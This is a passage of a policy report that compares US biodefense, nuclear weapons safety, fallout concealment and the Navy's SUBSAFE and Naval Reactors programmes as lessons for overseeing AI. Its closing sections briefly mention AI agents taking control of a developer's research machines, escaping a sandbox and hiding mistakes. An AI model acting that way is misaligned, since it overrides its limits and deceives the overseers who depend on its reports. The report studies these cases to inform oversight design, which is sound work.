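In 2013 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also awarded Moderna, then a young company, up to $25 million to develop mRNA drugs against emerging diseases and engineered biological weapons. An mRNA drug gives cells instructions for making a protein, so a company can quickly adapt it to a new germ.

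The US government also had a separate programme for natural disease. The H5N1 strain of bird flu reappeared in people in 2003 and killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, the White House announced a national influenza strategy in November 2005, and state health departments eventually received $550 million to prepare. A government preoccupied with terrorism could evidently take a natural threat seriously, although it acted after the virus had begun to spread.

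### BARDA, from anthrax to Moderna

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is an example of a security programme that came to be used against a natural disease. It grew out of BioShield, which offered companies a buyer but paid mostly on delivery, so a small company could run out of money long before it had anything to deliver.

In 2006 Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which created BARDA to fund the expensive later stages of development. The Act covered emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural", and BARDA's mission explicitly included pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, as *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* explains. From 2010 to 2019 BARDA spent $959 million on antibiotics, which hospitals need every day. It also learned to use flexible contracts to work with large drug companies on several products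 at once.

In April 2020 BARDA committed up to $483 million to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. That December the Food and Drug Administration authorized the vaccine for emergency use. The BioShield Act had given the agency that power in 2004 so that people could receive unapproved treatments after an attack, and the government first used it for anthrax vaccine in the armed forces.

Biodefense programmes clearly helped Moderna, but Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, goes too far in crediting long-standing biological-threat programmes with producing COVID-19 vaccines in under a year. Pfizer and BioNTech developed the first vaccine authorised in the US, and they did so without American development money, although they had a large advance order from the US government.

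Natural disease did not receive an equal share of the money, despite BARDA's wider mission. In a 2019 budget summary, ASPR, the HHS office that oversaw BARDA and the stockpile, listed $510 million for BioShield and $245 million for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases. A multi-year ASPR plan projected funding increases for anthrax, smallpox and influenza, and a net decrease for BARDA's proposed emerging-disease programme.

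### Which activities shared resources

The table gives a judgement on each activity, in the terms of the multitask model.

| Activity | What it shared with work on natural outbreaks | What it took from that work |
|---|---|---|
| Public health laboratories | Equipment, staff, testing methods | Very little |
| Microbiology research | Knowledge of coronaviruses, high-containment laboratories | Some scientists |
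| Emergency-use powers | The legal route for COVID-19 vaccines and tests | Nothing obvious |
| BARDA | Contracts and expertise in drug development | Perhaps some money for emerging diseases |
| Anthrax and smallpox purchases | Smallpox vaccine, which HHS used against mpox in 2022 | Stockpile money for masks |
| Smallpox vaccination campaign | Practice in running clinics | Nurses' time |

Sharing was greatest where the government created something general, such as a laboratory or a legal power, while competition was greatest over products for one threat, which HHS bought from a limited annual budget. The large funding increase after 2001 made sharing easier, because officials could add biodefense without cutting much else. Once budgets tightened, they had to choose, and products for one threat did better than general capacity.

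### How far the comparison extends to AI

A vaccine against a virus works the same way whether or not a person released the virus. Safeguards against AI misuse and misalignment overlap less. If an AI company checked its customers' identities and trained its model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, it would hinder criminals but do little about a model that deceives honest customers. Work on both problems needs secure test facilities and early access to models, which are the nearest equivalents of a public health laboratory.

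Natural outbreaks of SARS, H5N1 bird flu, pandemic influenza in 2009, Ebola and Zika also reminded officials that they needed more than anthrax vaccine. AI had no comparable series of public incidents before 2026. If the agent incidents continue, they may lead officials to plan for misalignment, as bird flu led them to plan for pandemics, but an overseer that waits for such incidents will act late.

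The agency in charge also matters. NIAID argued that if the biodefense money had gone to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, academic infectious disease researchers might have been left out. HHS had treated and studied natural disease for decades before it took on a security mission, so the biodefense record is a better guide to the UK institute or CAISI than to the NSA.

The routine health work that the smallpox campaign interrupted is probably the closest parallel to work on discrimination and consumer harm. A children's vaccination clinic needs the same nurses as a smallpox clinic but gains little from the smallpox vaccine. When biodefense work had wider benefits, they were mostly for other kinds of outbreak.

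## Nuclear weapons accidents and concealed harms under military custody

The Coast Guard, FEMA and the biodefense agencies dealt mostly with dangers they had not created, whereas the US nuclear weapons programme created many of its own. Its bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, and its tests and factories exposed Americans to radiation. The programme is therefore a useful comparison for an agency that would oversee AI while relying on AI itself. It was slow to protect its bombs against accidents but eventually did so, and it was much worse at admitting that it had harmed the public.

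### The always/never requirement

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never go off otherwise. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the arming and safety parts of US weapons, titled a documentary about its work "Always/Never". The "never" requirement covers accidents, equipment failures, human mistakes and malice. The two requirements conflict because an extra switch in the firing circuit makes an accidental explosion less likely but also adds one more way for the weapon to fail in a war.

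Early bombs were easier to keep safe because crews stored the nuclear core separately from the explosives. In the late 1950s the armed forces began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, with the core permanently inside. These were quicker to use, but their safety depended on switches. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

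A secret 1959 Sandia study acknowledged that useful weapons could not be absolutely safe and described safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages." Its apparent author, a young physicist named Carl Carlson, had to collect accident data from reluctant armed services. He also had military reasons to care about accidents, since the public reaction to one might force the country to cut its nuclear forces, or commanders might mistake one for the start of a war.

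### Goldsboro, 1961

On 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs was flying off the Atlantic coast. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, kept armed aircraft in the air around the clock. The bomber's right wing began to leak fuel, then broke off as the crew tried to return to their base in North Carolina. Three of the eight men on board died. Each bomb was about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, according to *Brush with Catastrophe* (Hancock, 2021).

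One bomb came down by parachute near Goldsboro, almost undamaged. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a classified Sandia review from 1987 that explains what happened inside it:

1. A pin held the bomb's electrical generator in its safe state. The pin was on a cord so that the crew could pull it from the cockpit, and the twisting of the aircraft pulled it out.
2. The bomb fell from the aircraft, which started the generator.
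3. Pressure switches registered the fall, the parachute opened, a timer ran and the batteries came on.
4. The bomb hit the ground, and a crush switch sent the signal to fire.
5. The ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe", and this prevented a nuclear explosion.

The second bomb fell without a parachute and buried itself in a muddy field. Its timer never started the high-voltage battery, so it was not close to a nuclear explosion. But the impact had turned its arming switch to the "armed" position and broken the switch's contacts. A crash could therefore defeat the kind of switch that had prevented a nuclear explosion in the first bomb. Sandia engineers also knew of more than 30 incidents in which a ready-safe switch was operated by accident.

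Goldsboro exposed a weakness in the Joint Chiefs' reasoning. They had been confident because four separate controls all had to operate before a weapon could detonate. Four controls that each fail once in 100 cases will all fail together once in 100 million cases, but only if the failures are independent. At Goldsboro a single event, the break-up of the aircraft, set off most of the arming steps.

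According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to the crash. The kit was available, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. Nobody had a procedure for checking that the armed services installed such modifications promptly. After the accident, the Air Force kept bombs of this type off alert until it had modified them.

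The case doesn't show that the military cared only about readiness, since Thomas Power, the general in charge of the Strategic Air Command, had proposed removing the cords two years earlier. He did so because he thought another arrangement would work better operationally. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told officials in 1963 that the country had avoided a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance", but some official statements to the public denied any danger of an explosion. A classified assessment by Parker Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor, which became public only in 2013, concluded that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" prevented a catastrophe.

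### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven crew members. Conventional explosives in some of the B-52's hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Another bomb lay on the Mediterranean seabed for months. Because of US and Spanish secrecy, Air Force press officers had to call it "the thing that is not a bomb", according to the National Security Archive.

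Two years later a B-52 crashed on sea ice near Thule, Greenland. One crew member died, and the four bombs on board broke up and spread radioactive debris. The Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air that year.

In September 1980, at a silo near Damascus, Arkansas, a maintenance worker dropped a metal socket that punctured a Titan II missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later, killing one airman and throwing the warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate.

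### Sandia's campaign for safer designs

After Thule, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that made the weapons, adopted numerical safety standards. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation was not to exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident.

By 1972, Sandia had a design to meet the standard. It put the firing circuit in a protected region behind two "strong links", which block the current until each receives the right signal. One needs a coded input from the operator, and the other responds only to the motion of a flight to the target, which a crash is unlikely to reproduce. A "weak link" inside the region fails early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to detonate.

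This design first entered service in 1977, in one version of the B61 bomb. The ageing F-4 aircraft that carried the bomb could not send the coded signal in flight. Stevens argued that ground crews should send it as late as possible, when they unlocked the bomb for use. The Air Force instead bypassed that strong link during loading, so the bombs sat on alert aircraft with one of their two main safety features disabled.

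Older bombs were a bigger problem. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, and Robert Peurifoy, its director of weapon development, proposed fitting them with the new system. The first opposition came from within Sandia, where two other vice-presidents argued that a retrofit would imply that the laboratory had made mistakes and would take resources from more interesting research. Fowler then sent the proposal to Washington in a formal letter that November. He wanted the government to retire or retrofit seven types of weapon, replace four others, and meanwhile keep the weapons off quick-reaction alert unless national security absolutely required it.

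Fowler and Peurifoy supported their case with a display of circuit boards from weapons that had burned in tests and accidents. Charred insulation can conduct electricity along paths the designers never intended. Donald Cotter, a Pentagon official who had worked at Sandia, reacted angrily. "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe," he said, according to a source cited by Burr (2014) in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*. Stevens, who took part in the campaign and is not a neutral witness, thought most of the official response was delay disguised as further safety studies.

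Stevens did praise the technical quality of some of those studies, which identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, they could keep studying the problem and wait for better weapons. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979. A presidential task group later found it "distressing" that modifications did not begin until 1984, although engineers had identified the technical means in 1973.

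### The Drell panel

*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990) gives direct evidence that military priorities crowded out safety. It contains the findings of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, whom Congress asked in 1990 to review the safety of nuclear weapons. They found that Cold War programmes had prioritised military requirements such as a warhead's power for its weight and a missile's range. Safety "was not viewed with the same urgency", and money for improving the stockpile had gone first to new weapons. Serious problems went unattended for at least a decade after officials knew of them.

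The panel also criticised the government's safety reviews. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the two main review groups, and most members usually reported to that service. An officer who found a fault might have to embarrass the people who decided his promotion. The panel recommended "red teams" of specialists who had not worked on the weapon, with a direct route to the secretaries of defence and energy. It also wanted officials to have to prove that a system was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was unsafe, as they often had.

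One of the panel's concerns was the W-88 warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. Its designers could have used an insensitive explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a fire or crash. But this explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, and the Navy overruled the safety experts rather than accept a shorter range or fewer warheads on each missile. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Dick Cheney, then defence secretary, insisted the W-88 was safe "when properly and safely deployed".

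The government set standards for accidental nuclear detonation in 1968 but still had no numerical standard for plutonium dispersal in 1990. An accidental detonation could have started a war or deprived the armed forces of their weapons, while scattered plutonium mainly threatened people near the accident. The government was thus slower to set a standard for the harm that did less damage to the military mission.

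According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, most of the panel's concerns were resolved later in the 1990s, largely because the government retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War therefore brought about some of the changes that Sandia's engineers had asked for in 1974.

### Luck or good design

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the nuclear record to test two theories. The first holds that organisations can run dangerous technology with almost no serious accidents if their leaders put safety first, build in back-ups and learn from mistakes. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and that leave little time to intervene. Sagan expected the nuclear force to be a good case for the first theory, but he found many close calls and organisations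 that often failed to learn from them.

Thule was one of his examples. The bomber was there partly to watch over an early-warning radar station, so that commanders would know whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. This back-up created a new way to start a war by mistake, because if the crash had set off a bomb near the station, the station and the aircraft would have gone silent at the same time, as they would have in a Soviet strike.

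Others put more weight on the outcome. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, called the nuclear safety record "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, written for Congress. Drell's panel also praised the armed services' care and noted that no accident had produced a nuclear explosion. Defenders can say that safeguards come in layers because some will fail. Palomares was a real test of the design, since the conventional explosives went off and the bombs still produced no nuclear yield.

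But the lack of detonations is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each serious accident carried a one-in-20 chance of a nuclear explosion, ten such accidents would still pass without one about 60% of the time. The record therefore can't show whether the risk was that high or met the official standard of one in a million. The engineers' knowledge of switches and burned circuit boards was better evidence, and officials in the 1970s gave it too little weight. Sagan's reading better fits the period before the retrofits, although the layered defences did work every time.

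### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the wartime bomb project in 1947. It had civilian leaders, but its main task was to make nuclear weapons, so it was a civilian body with a security mission. From 1951 it tested bombs above ground in Nevada. It was also responsible for the safety of people living downwind, and it assured them that the fallout was harmless.

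In spring 1953, a series of unusually dirty nuclear tests dropped fallout on flocks of sheep. The AEC had fired some of the bombs from low towers, which drew tons of soil and steel into the clouds, according to the Deseret News' *AEC concealed cause of sheep deaths*. Kern Bulloch and other ranchers found dead sheep, sheep with burns, and deformed lambs. Bulloch remembered that government scientists were stunned by their Geiger counter readings, but they blamed malnutrition in their final report, according to Intermountain Histories' *Bullock v. United States*.

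The ranchers sued, and at the 1956 trial the government argued that poor grazing had killed the sheep. A veterinarian named Thompsett had originally blamed fallout. The ranchers' lawyer interviewed him before the trial, concluded that he had changed his mind, and did not call him as a witness, according to the Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990). Judge Sherman Christensen ruled for the government.

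In 1982 the same judge, Christensen, decided that the government had committed "a fraud upon the court". The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reported that he withdrew his 1956 judgments and ordered a new trial over the loss of 4,390 sheep. A congressional subcommittee had concluded in 1980 that the government lied about the dangers of fallout. The ranchers never got their new trial, because an appeals panel under Chief Judge Seth reversed Christensen's decision in 1983 and the full appeals court also ruled against them in 1985. The 1982 finding is the considered view of the judge who heard both cases, but it has no legal force.

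People who lived downwind did little better. Nearly 1,200 plaintiffs sued over some 500 deaths and injuries. In 1984 Judge Bruce Jenkins ruled that fallout had caused the cancers of ten victims, among them Sheldon Nisson, a boy from Washington, Utah, who died of leukaemia. Andersen's *Atomic Test Case* quotes his mother: "All the while, the Government kept saying that it wouldn't hurt us." The LSU Law Center's *Atomic Fallout Cases* explains that an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law gives the government immunity for its discretionary decisions. The court did not find that the tests were harmless.

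### The Green Run and the radiation experiments

The Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium for bombs. It normally let used reactor fuel cool for about three months before processing it, so that most of the radioactive iodine would decay. On 2 and 3 December 1949 it processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days and released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131. The purpose was to let the Air Force practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Officials did not warn local people, who learned of the release, known as the "Green Run", only in 1986, when the Department of Energy made thousands of pages of Hanford records public.

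The release was a deliberate part of the mission, so an accident-prevention programme would not have prevented the harm it caused. An AI parallel would be a security agency testing a surveillance system on the public without telling anyone.

The government also ran radiation experiments on people. An advisory committee set up by President Clinton reported in October 1995 that it had identified nearly 4,000 between 1944 and 1974. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers that were unlikely to cause harm. In some of the worst cases, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between 1945 and 1947, almost all without informed consent.

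The committee's evidence helps show why officials concealed human experiments. An AEC memorandum of April 1947 ordered staff to classify documents about the experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". This information would have been of little use to the Soviet Union, and officials were using a system for protecting national secrets to protect themselves.

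### Compensation

Around 1980, a federal task force unanimously concluded that fallout had "in all probability" caused a small number of deaths and illnesses and that the government should accept responsibility. The White House disbanded the task force, according to the journalist Stranaham. In 1990, Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which apologised and offered $50,000 to people who developed certain cancers after living in listed areas downwind of the tests. Claimants did not have to prove that fallout had caused their illness.

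The law expired in June 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000 and extended coverage to more areas, including all of New Mexico and communities near bomb-programme waste in Missouri. Claims are open until the end of 2027. People who lived downwind of Hanford are still not covered. At every stage, the remedy came from Congress, the courts or the press, while the agency that caused the harm resisted.

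### Four causes, and an overseer that uses AI

Four pressures led to neglect or concealment. An overseer that buys AI for its own operations would face all of them to some degree. The NSA is close to being such an overseer, because it assesses frontier models' hacking abilities while the president wants security agencies to adopt AI faster.

| Cause | Clearest nuclear example | In an overseer that buys and uses AI |
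|---|---|---|
| Mission priority | Delayed retrofits; the bypassed strong link | Present, since safeguards can make AI slower or less useful |
| Secrecy | The Green Run; the Goldsboro assessment | Present, especially where tests are classified |
| One body both promotes and regulates | The AEC tested bombs and judged the fallout | Present for the agency's own systems |
| Fear of liability | The 1947 memorandum; the sheep case | Present for harm from its own use, weaker for harm from private use |

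**Mission priority** best explains the slow retrofits. A commander might similarly save time by switching off a requirement that a person approve an AI agent's risky actions. But the mission also gave the military a reason to prevent accidental detonations, and security agencies likewise want their own AI systems to obey orders. They would probably notice disobedience sooner, because AI agents fail much more often than bombs explode by accident. Mission pressure can also be managed, since the Navy ran its nuclear reactors under the same Cold War demands with a far better safety record.

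**Secrecy** made the other causes worse by hiding their effects from people who might have objected. It also hindered experts such as Carlson, who struggled to obtain accident data. A classified AI test could fail in ways that other testers never hear about.

**Conflicting roles** are the easiest of the four to remove by reorganising. After 1954 the AEC also had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But weapons stayed with the agency that developed them, and the slow retrofits continued. To avoid the same problem with AI, a government could let the NSA test models for hacking while another body tested the systems the NSA uses. A purely regulatory agency that used no AI would avoid this conflict, though secrecy could still be a problem.

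**Fear of liability** matters most for domestic harms. Developers would normally face the lawsuits over a private company's lending model, so the overseer would have little to hide. But if the government itself used AI to choose whom to investigate or deport, an agency that found its model was wrongly flagging members of one ethnic group would be collecting evidence for lawsuits against itself. Victims would find it hard to gather that evidence themselves, because one wrongful investigation doesn't show that a model is biased, just as one case of leukaemia didn't show whether fallout had caused it.

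## Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE: safety programmes inside the Navy

While Sandia's engineers struggled to get safer bombs into service, the US Navy was running two safety programmes with much better results. SUBSAFE, the Submarine Safety Program, aims to stop submarines from flooding and sinking. Naval Reactors designs and controls the reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Flooding and reactor accidents can happen without an adversary, yet the Navy has kept both dangers under control for decades. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that an organisation with a security mission must neglect safety.

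### The loss of Thresher

USS Thresher, then the Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, about 200 miles off the north-east coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), delivered to Congress, describes what the Navy thinks happened.

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, but only where this would not delay the ship. About 14% of those joints were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The submarine still went to sea, where one or more joints probably gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface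 by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system froze and blocked the pipes.

A former Navy analyst who studied underwater sound recordings of the 1963 sinking calls the flooding explanation "erroneous" in USS Virginia Base's *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*. If he is right, a leaking joint did not start the disaster, but the Navy still had good reason to change its practices because the inspectors had found bad joints.

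### How SUBSAFE works

The Navy immediately restricted how deep its submarines could dive. It created SUBSAFE that June and issued the detailed requirements in December. The programme covers only keeping water out of the hull and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other Navy programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactor safety. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who pioneered the study of safety in complex systems, argues that this narrow focus made the extra rigour more practical and easier to accept.

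Certification works as follows:

1. The Navy writes the SUBSAFE requirements into the contract to build or overhaul a submarine. They apply to every part that matters for watertightness or recovery.
2. Workers record each weld, test and material as they go, and sign for their work. The Navy calls these records "objective quality evidence". Without them it will not certify the submarine, however good the work was.
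3. The shipyard states that it has complied. Navy supervisors at the yard make their own statement, and auditors check a sample of the records and equipment.
4. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with the technical authority and the safety office present. Any of these participants can stop the process until someone resolves a problem.
5. The submarine goes on sea trials, and the Navy reviews the evidence again before allowing unrestricted operations.
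6. Any later work on the certified parts needs a fresh set of signed records, and crews and shipyards inspect critical equipment at fixed intervals.

The three offices in step 4 have separate jobs. The technical authority sets the standards and approves acceptable designs. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, can choose only from those designs. The safety office checks that both follow the rules.

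Audit teams have 20 to 30 members, and about 80% of them come from other SUBSAFE sites. Leveson describes the audits as a kind of peer review in which the auditors also learn from the people they are checking. Staff must report a significant breach to headquarters within 24 hours. At annual training, they watch a video about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

A review of SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success" and found that people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than firm requirements. The Navy made the safety office an independent organisation in 1985. After 1986 it audited shipyards and its own headquarters as well as individual submarines.

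### Submarine losses before and after 1963

Sullivan counts 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Leveson counts 15, because her list omits R-19, which the British were operating when a Canadian warship rammed it in 1942. Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that any total depends on how one counts cases such as submarines the Navy raised and returned to service. The table uses Sullivan's count.

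| Period | Submarines lost outside combat |
|---|---|
| 1915–1927 | 7 |
| 1928–1945 | 6 |
| 1946 to April 1963, including Thresher | 3 |
| Since June 1963, with SUBSAFE certification | 0 |
| Since June 1963, without certification | 1 (Scorpion) |

The Navy usually compares one submarine loss every three years before SUBSAFE with almost none since, which overstates the programme's effect. Losses had already slowed to about one every six years after the Second World War. But even at that rate, the Navy would have lost about ten more submarines by now.

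USS Scorpion sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy counts it separately from SUBSAFE submarines because it had no SUBSAFE certificate. Scorpion was due for a major overhaul in 1967, but the Navy, under Cold War pressure, was looking for ways to shorten overhauls. According to Leveson, the chief of naval operations allowed a reduced overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections. Scorpion therefore never got the improved emergency blow system that the Navy had designed after Thresher sank.

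Sullivan also says that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion. Leveson agrees that the most likely cause was the explosion of one of the submarine's own torpedoes. But the Naval Sea Systems Command, which runs SUBSAFE, says Scorpion sank for unknown reasons. If the cause is unknown, nobody can be sure that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss.

Leaving Scorpion out makes sense for judging whether certification works, but less sense for judging whether a military service will keep to its safety rules when it is in a hurry. Scorpion is a clear case of haste crowding out safety, only four years after the Navy wrote the rules.

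### Naval Reactors

Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, went to the Oak Ridge laboratory after the Second World War to learn about reactors, and took charge of the Navy's new nuclear power branch in 1948. He ran the programme for more than 33 years. The first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, went to sea in 1955.

Rickover worked for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and the joint arrangement continued after him. President Reagan set it out in Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, and Congress later wrote it into law. The director is both a Navy admiral and a deputy administrator of the Energy Department's nuclear security agency. The law makes the programme responsible for naval reactors from research and design to operation and disposal, and for selecting and training the people who run them.

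A small headquarters staff makes all the major technical decisions, according to the programme's own handbook (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025). It keeps representatives at the laboratories, shipyards and main contractors. Houston (2025), then the programme's director, told a Senate subcommittee that he supervised the laboratories himself. Future operators spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 learning on a working reactor. Officers must pass a headquarters examination to qualify as engineers and complete a headquarters course before commanding a nuclear-powered ship.

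The director's term is at least eight years, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program lists two directors who served eight years each from 1996 to 2012, but their successor, John Richardson, left after three to become head of the Navy. Even three years is long compared with recent tenures at CAISI, which lost two directors within a few months in 2026.

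### Who vouches for the reactor record

By April 2026 the Navy's nuclear ships had travelled more than 179 million miles, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026). *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, from the US military's news service DVIDS, gives totals of 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia wrote that the naval reactor programme had never had a reactor accident.

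That is a much longer record than the nuclear weapons record. If there were no accidents in 7,700 reactor-years, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one accident per 2,600 reactor-years. But the Navy operates 97 reactors, so the record alone cannot rule out a rate as high as one accident in the fleet about every 26 years.

Nearly all these figures come from the programme or people close to it. Hruby called the record "near flawless" in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program 75th Anniversary*, but she headed the agency that contains Naval Reactors. The programme also publishes the annual environmental reports on its own operations. Civilian nuclear regulators review new naval designs but do not license them, and much of the technical detail is secret.

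Outsiders have examined both programmes, though. NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) describes a joint exercise in which NASA staff studied SUBSAFE closely and visited Naval Reactors several times. In 1991, Congress's auditors found the environmental and safety practices at Naval Reactors' laboratories and training reactors adequate. Other countries can also take their own radiation measurements when nuclear ships visit. A sunken submarine or a melted core would be very hard to hide, so the reported absence of major disasters is credible. The public has less reason to be confident about smaller leaks and errors.

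### Why the programmes worked, tested against the Navy's other accidents

The Columbia board compared NASA with both Navy programmes and considered independence the main difference. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE keep technical decisions and their funding away from managers concerned with cost and schedule, while NASA's safety offices got much of their money from the projects they were supposed to check. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers for its roughly 4,000 most critical components. SUBSAFE grants few waivers, and the board found it "relatively immune to budget pressures".

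The 2017 destroyer collisions support this explanation. USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain hit merchant ships in Asian waters within about two months of each other, and 17 sailors died. The Navy also had a certification system for destroyer crews, but GAO found that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. Commanders needed the ships at sea and could accept a plan for managing the gaps instead of a current certificate. After the collisions, the Navy set up a separate group in Japan to oversee training and certification. These failures happened in the same service and chain of command as SUBSAFE, so military discipline alone cannot explain SUBSAFE's success.

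However, independence can't explain the whole record. SUBSAFE also lost no certified submarines in the 22 years before its safety office became independent in 1985.

Documented evidence is another plausible reason, since a signed record of every weld makes it harder for a manager to assume the work is sound. But records can be false. From 1985 to 2017 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State faked strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, and the Navy's checks missed it for three decades. No submarine sank as a result, perhaps because the Navy builds in wide safety margins.

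Both programmes also work hard to remember past accidents. By 2003 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the 1986 Challenger shuttle disaster, and NASA managers took the course too. Remembering accidents has helped the Navy much less where it has not enforced the lessons. In 2012 a shipyard fire damaged the submarine USS Miami so badly that the Navy scrapped it. The Navy then wrote new fire rules for ships under repair, but in July 2020 the assault ship USS Bonhomme Richard burned for more than four days during maintenance in San Diego, and the Navy scrapped it too. Navy investigators found that the crew had failed in 14 consecutive drills to get firefighting agent on to a fire in time. In 2014 the Navy also found that instructors at Naval Reactors' Charleston training site had been sharing examination answers for at least seven years.

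SUBSAFE's figures omit the loss of Miami, which burned in dock, because the programme's narrow scope excludes fire. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at speed, killing one sailor. People in SUBSAFE count this as a success because the hull held and the submarine returned to port under its own power. They are right about the part they were responsible for, but the collision was still a serious navigation accident.

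Rickover thought that if you could not point to the person responsible for a failure, "then you have never had anyone really responsible". Leveson, by contrast, calls blame "the enemy of safety" because it makes people hide mistakes. SUBSAFE combines the two ideas. Each worker signs for the work beforehand, but audits are meant to improve the submarines, not to punish people.

Safety also served the Navy's mission unusually well. A submarine that floods or loses power is useless in war, and more than 50 countries and dependencies let US nuclear ships visit, partly because of their safety record. In terms of the multitask model, safety work and military work often helped each other, though that doesn't always protect safety. The Navy had the same reason to prevent fires on its assault ships, but one still burned out. The nuclear weapons programme had similar reasons to prevent accidents and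 still took decades to replace its least safe bombs.

### What an AI overseer would need

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI and argues that AI policy had not yet incorporated them. Many of those lessons would transfer easily. SUBSAFE involves about 40,000 people, many of them at private contractors, which shows that companies can work under such rules. But the Navy's success also depended on four conditions that a body overseeing AI would meet only partly.

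SUBSAFE guards against a failure that is easy to define, since people rarely disagree about whether water has entered the hull. Some AI failures are almost as clear, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox that should have isolated it. Deception is harder to define, because an agent that widens a confidence interval may have a good reason or may be hiding a mistake. Discrimination is in some ways easier, because an overseer can calculate how often a lending model approves men and women with the same finances. But people disagree about which gaps are unfair, and a government can change its policy on whether to count them, as the US did with disparate impact.

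The people who run and build the Navy's submarines share the risk if SUBSAFE fails. Crews depend on it for their lives, and many designers and senior managers go along on sea trials. AI developers bear some of the harm from misalignment, as OpenAI did when agents took control of its research machines, but Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer had no say in the tests that affected them. A rejected borrower has even less influence over the bank's model. Bearing the harm also isn't enough to ensure safety, since the destroyers' commanders let certifications lapse even though their own sailors were at risk.

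**Authority to stop work.** Each of the three SUBSAFE offices can hold up a submarine. Neither the UK institute nor CAISSI has that power over AI models. The US government did hold back Anthropic's models with export controls, but as an emergency measure, without a settled standard or an independent technical authority. Unlike any AI regulator, the Navy is also the only customer, so a shipyard cannot sell a rejected submarine to someone else.

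The will to use that authority matters as much as having it. Dulac and colleagues point out that in peacetime the Navy can keep a submarine in port until it meets its safety goals. Officials who believe they are racing China may feel pressure to put speed ahead of safety, like the admirals who sent Scorpion back to sea in 1967.

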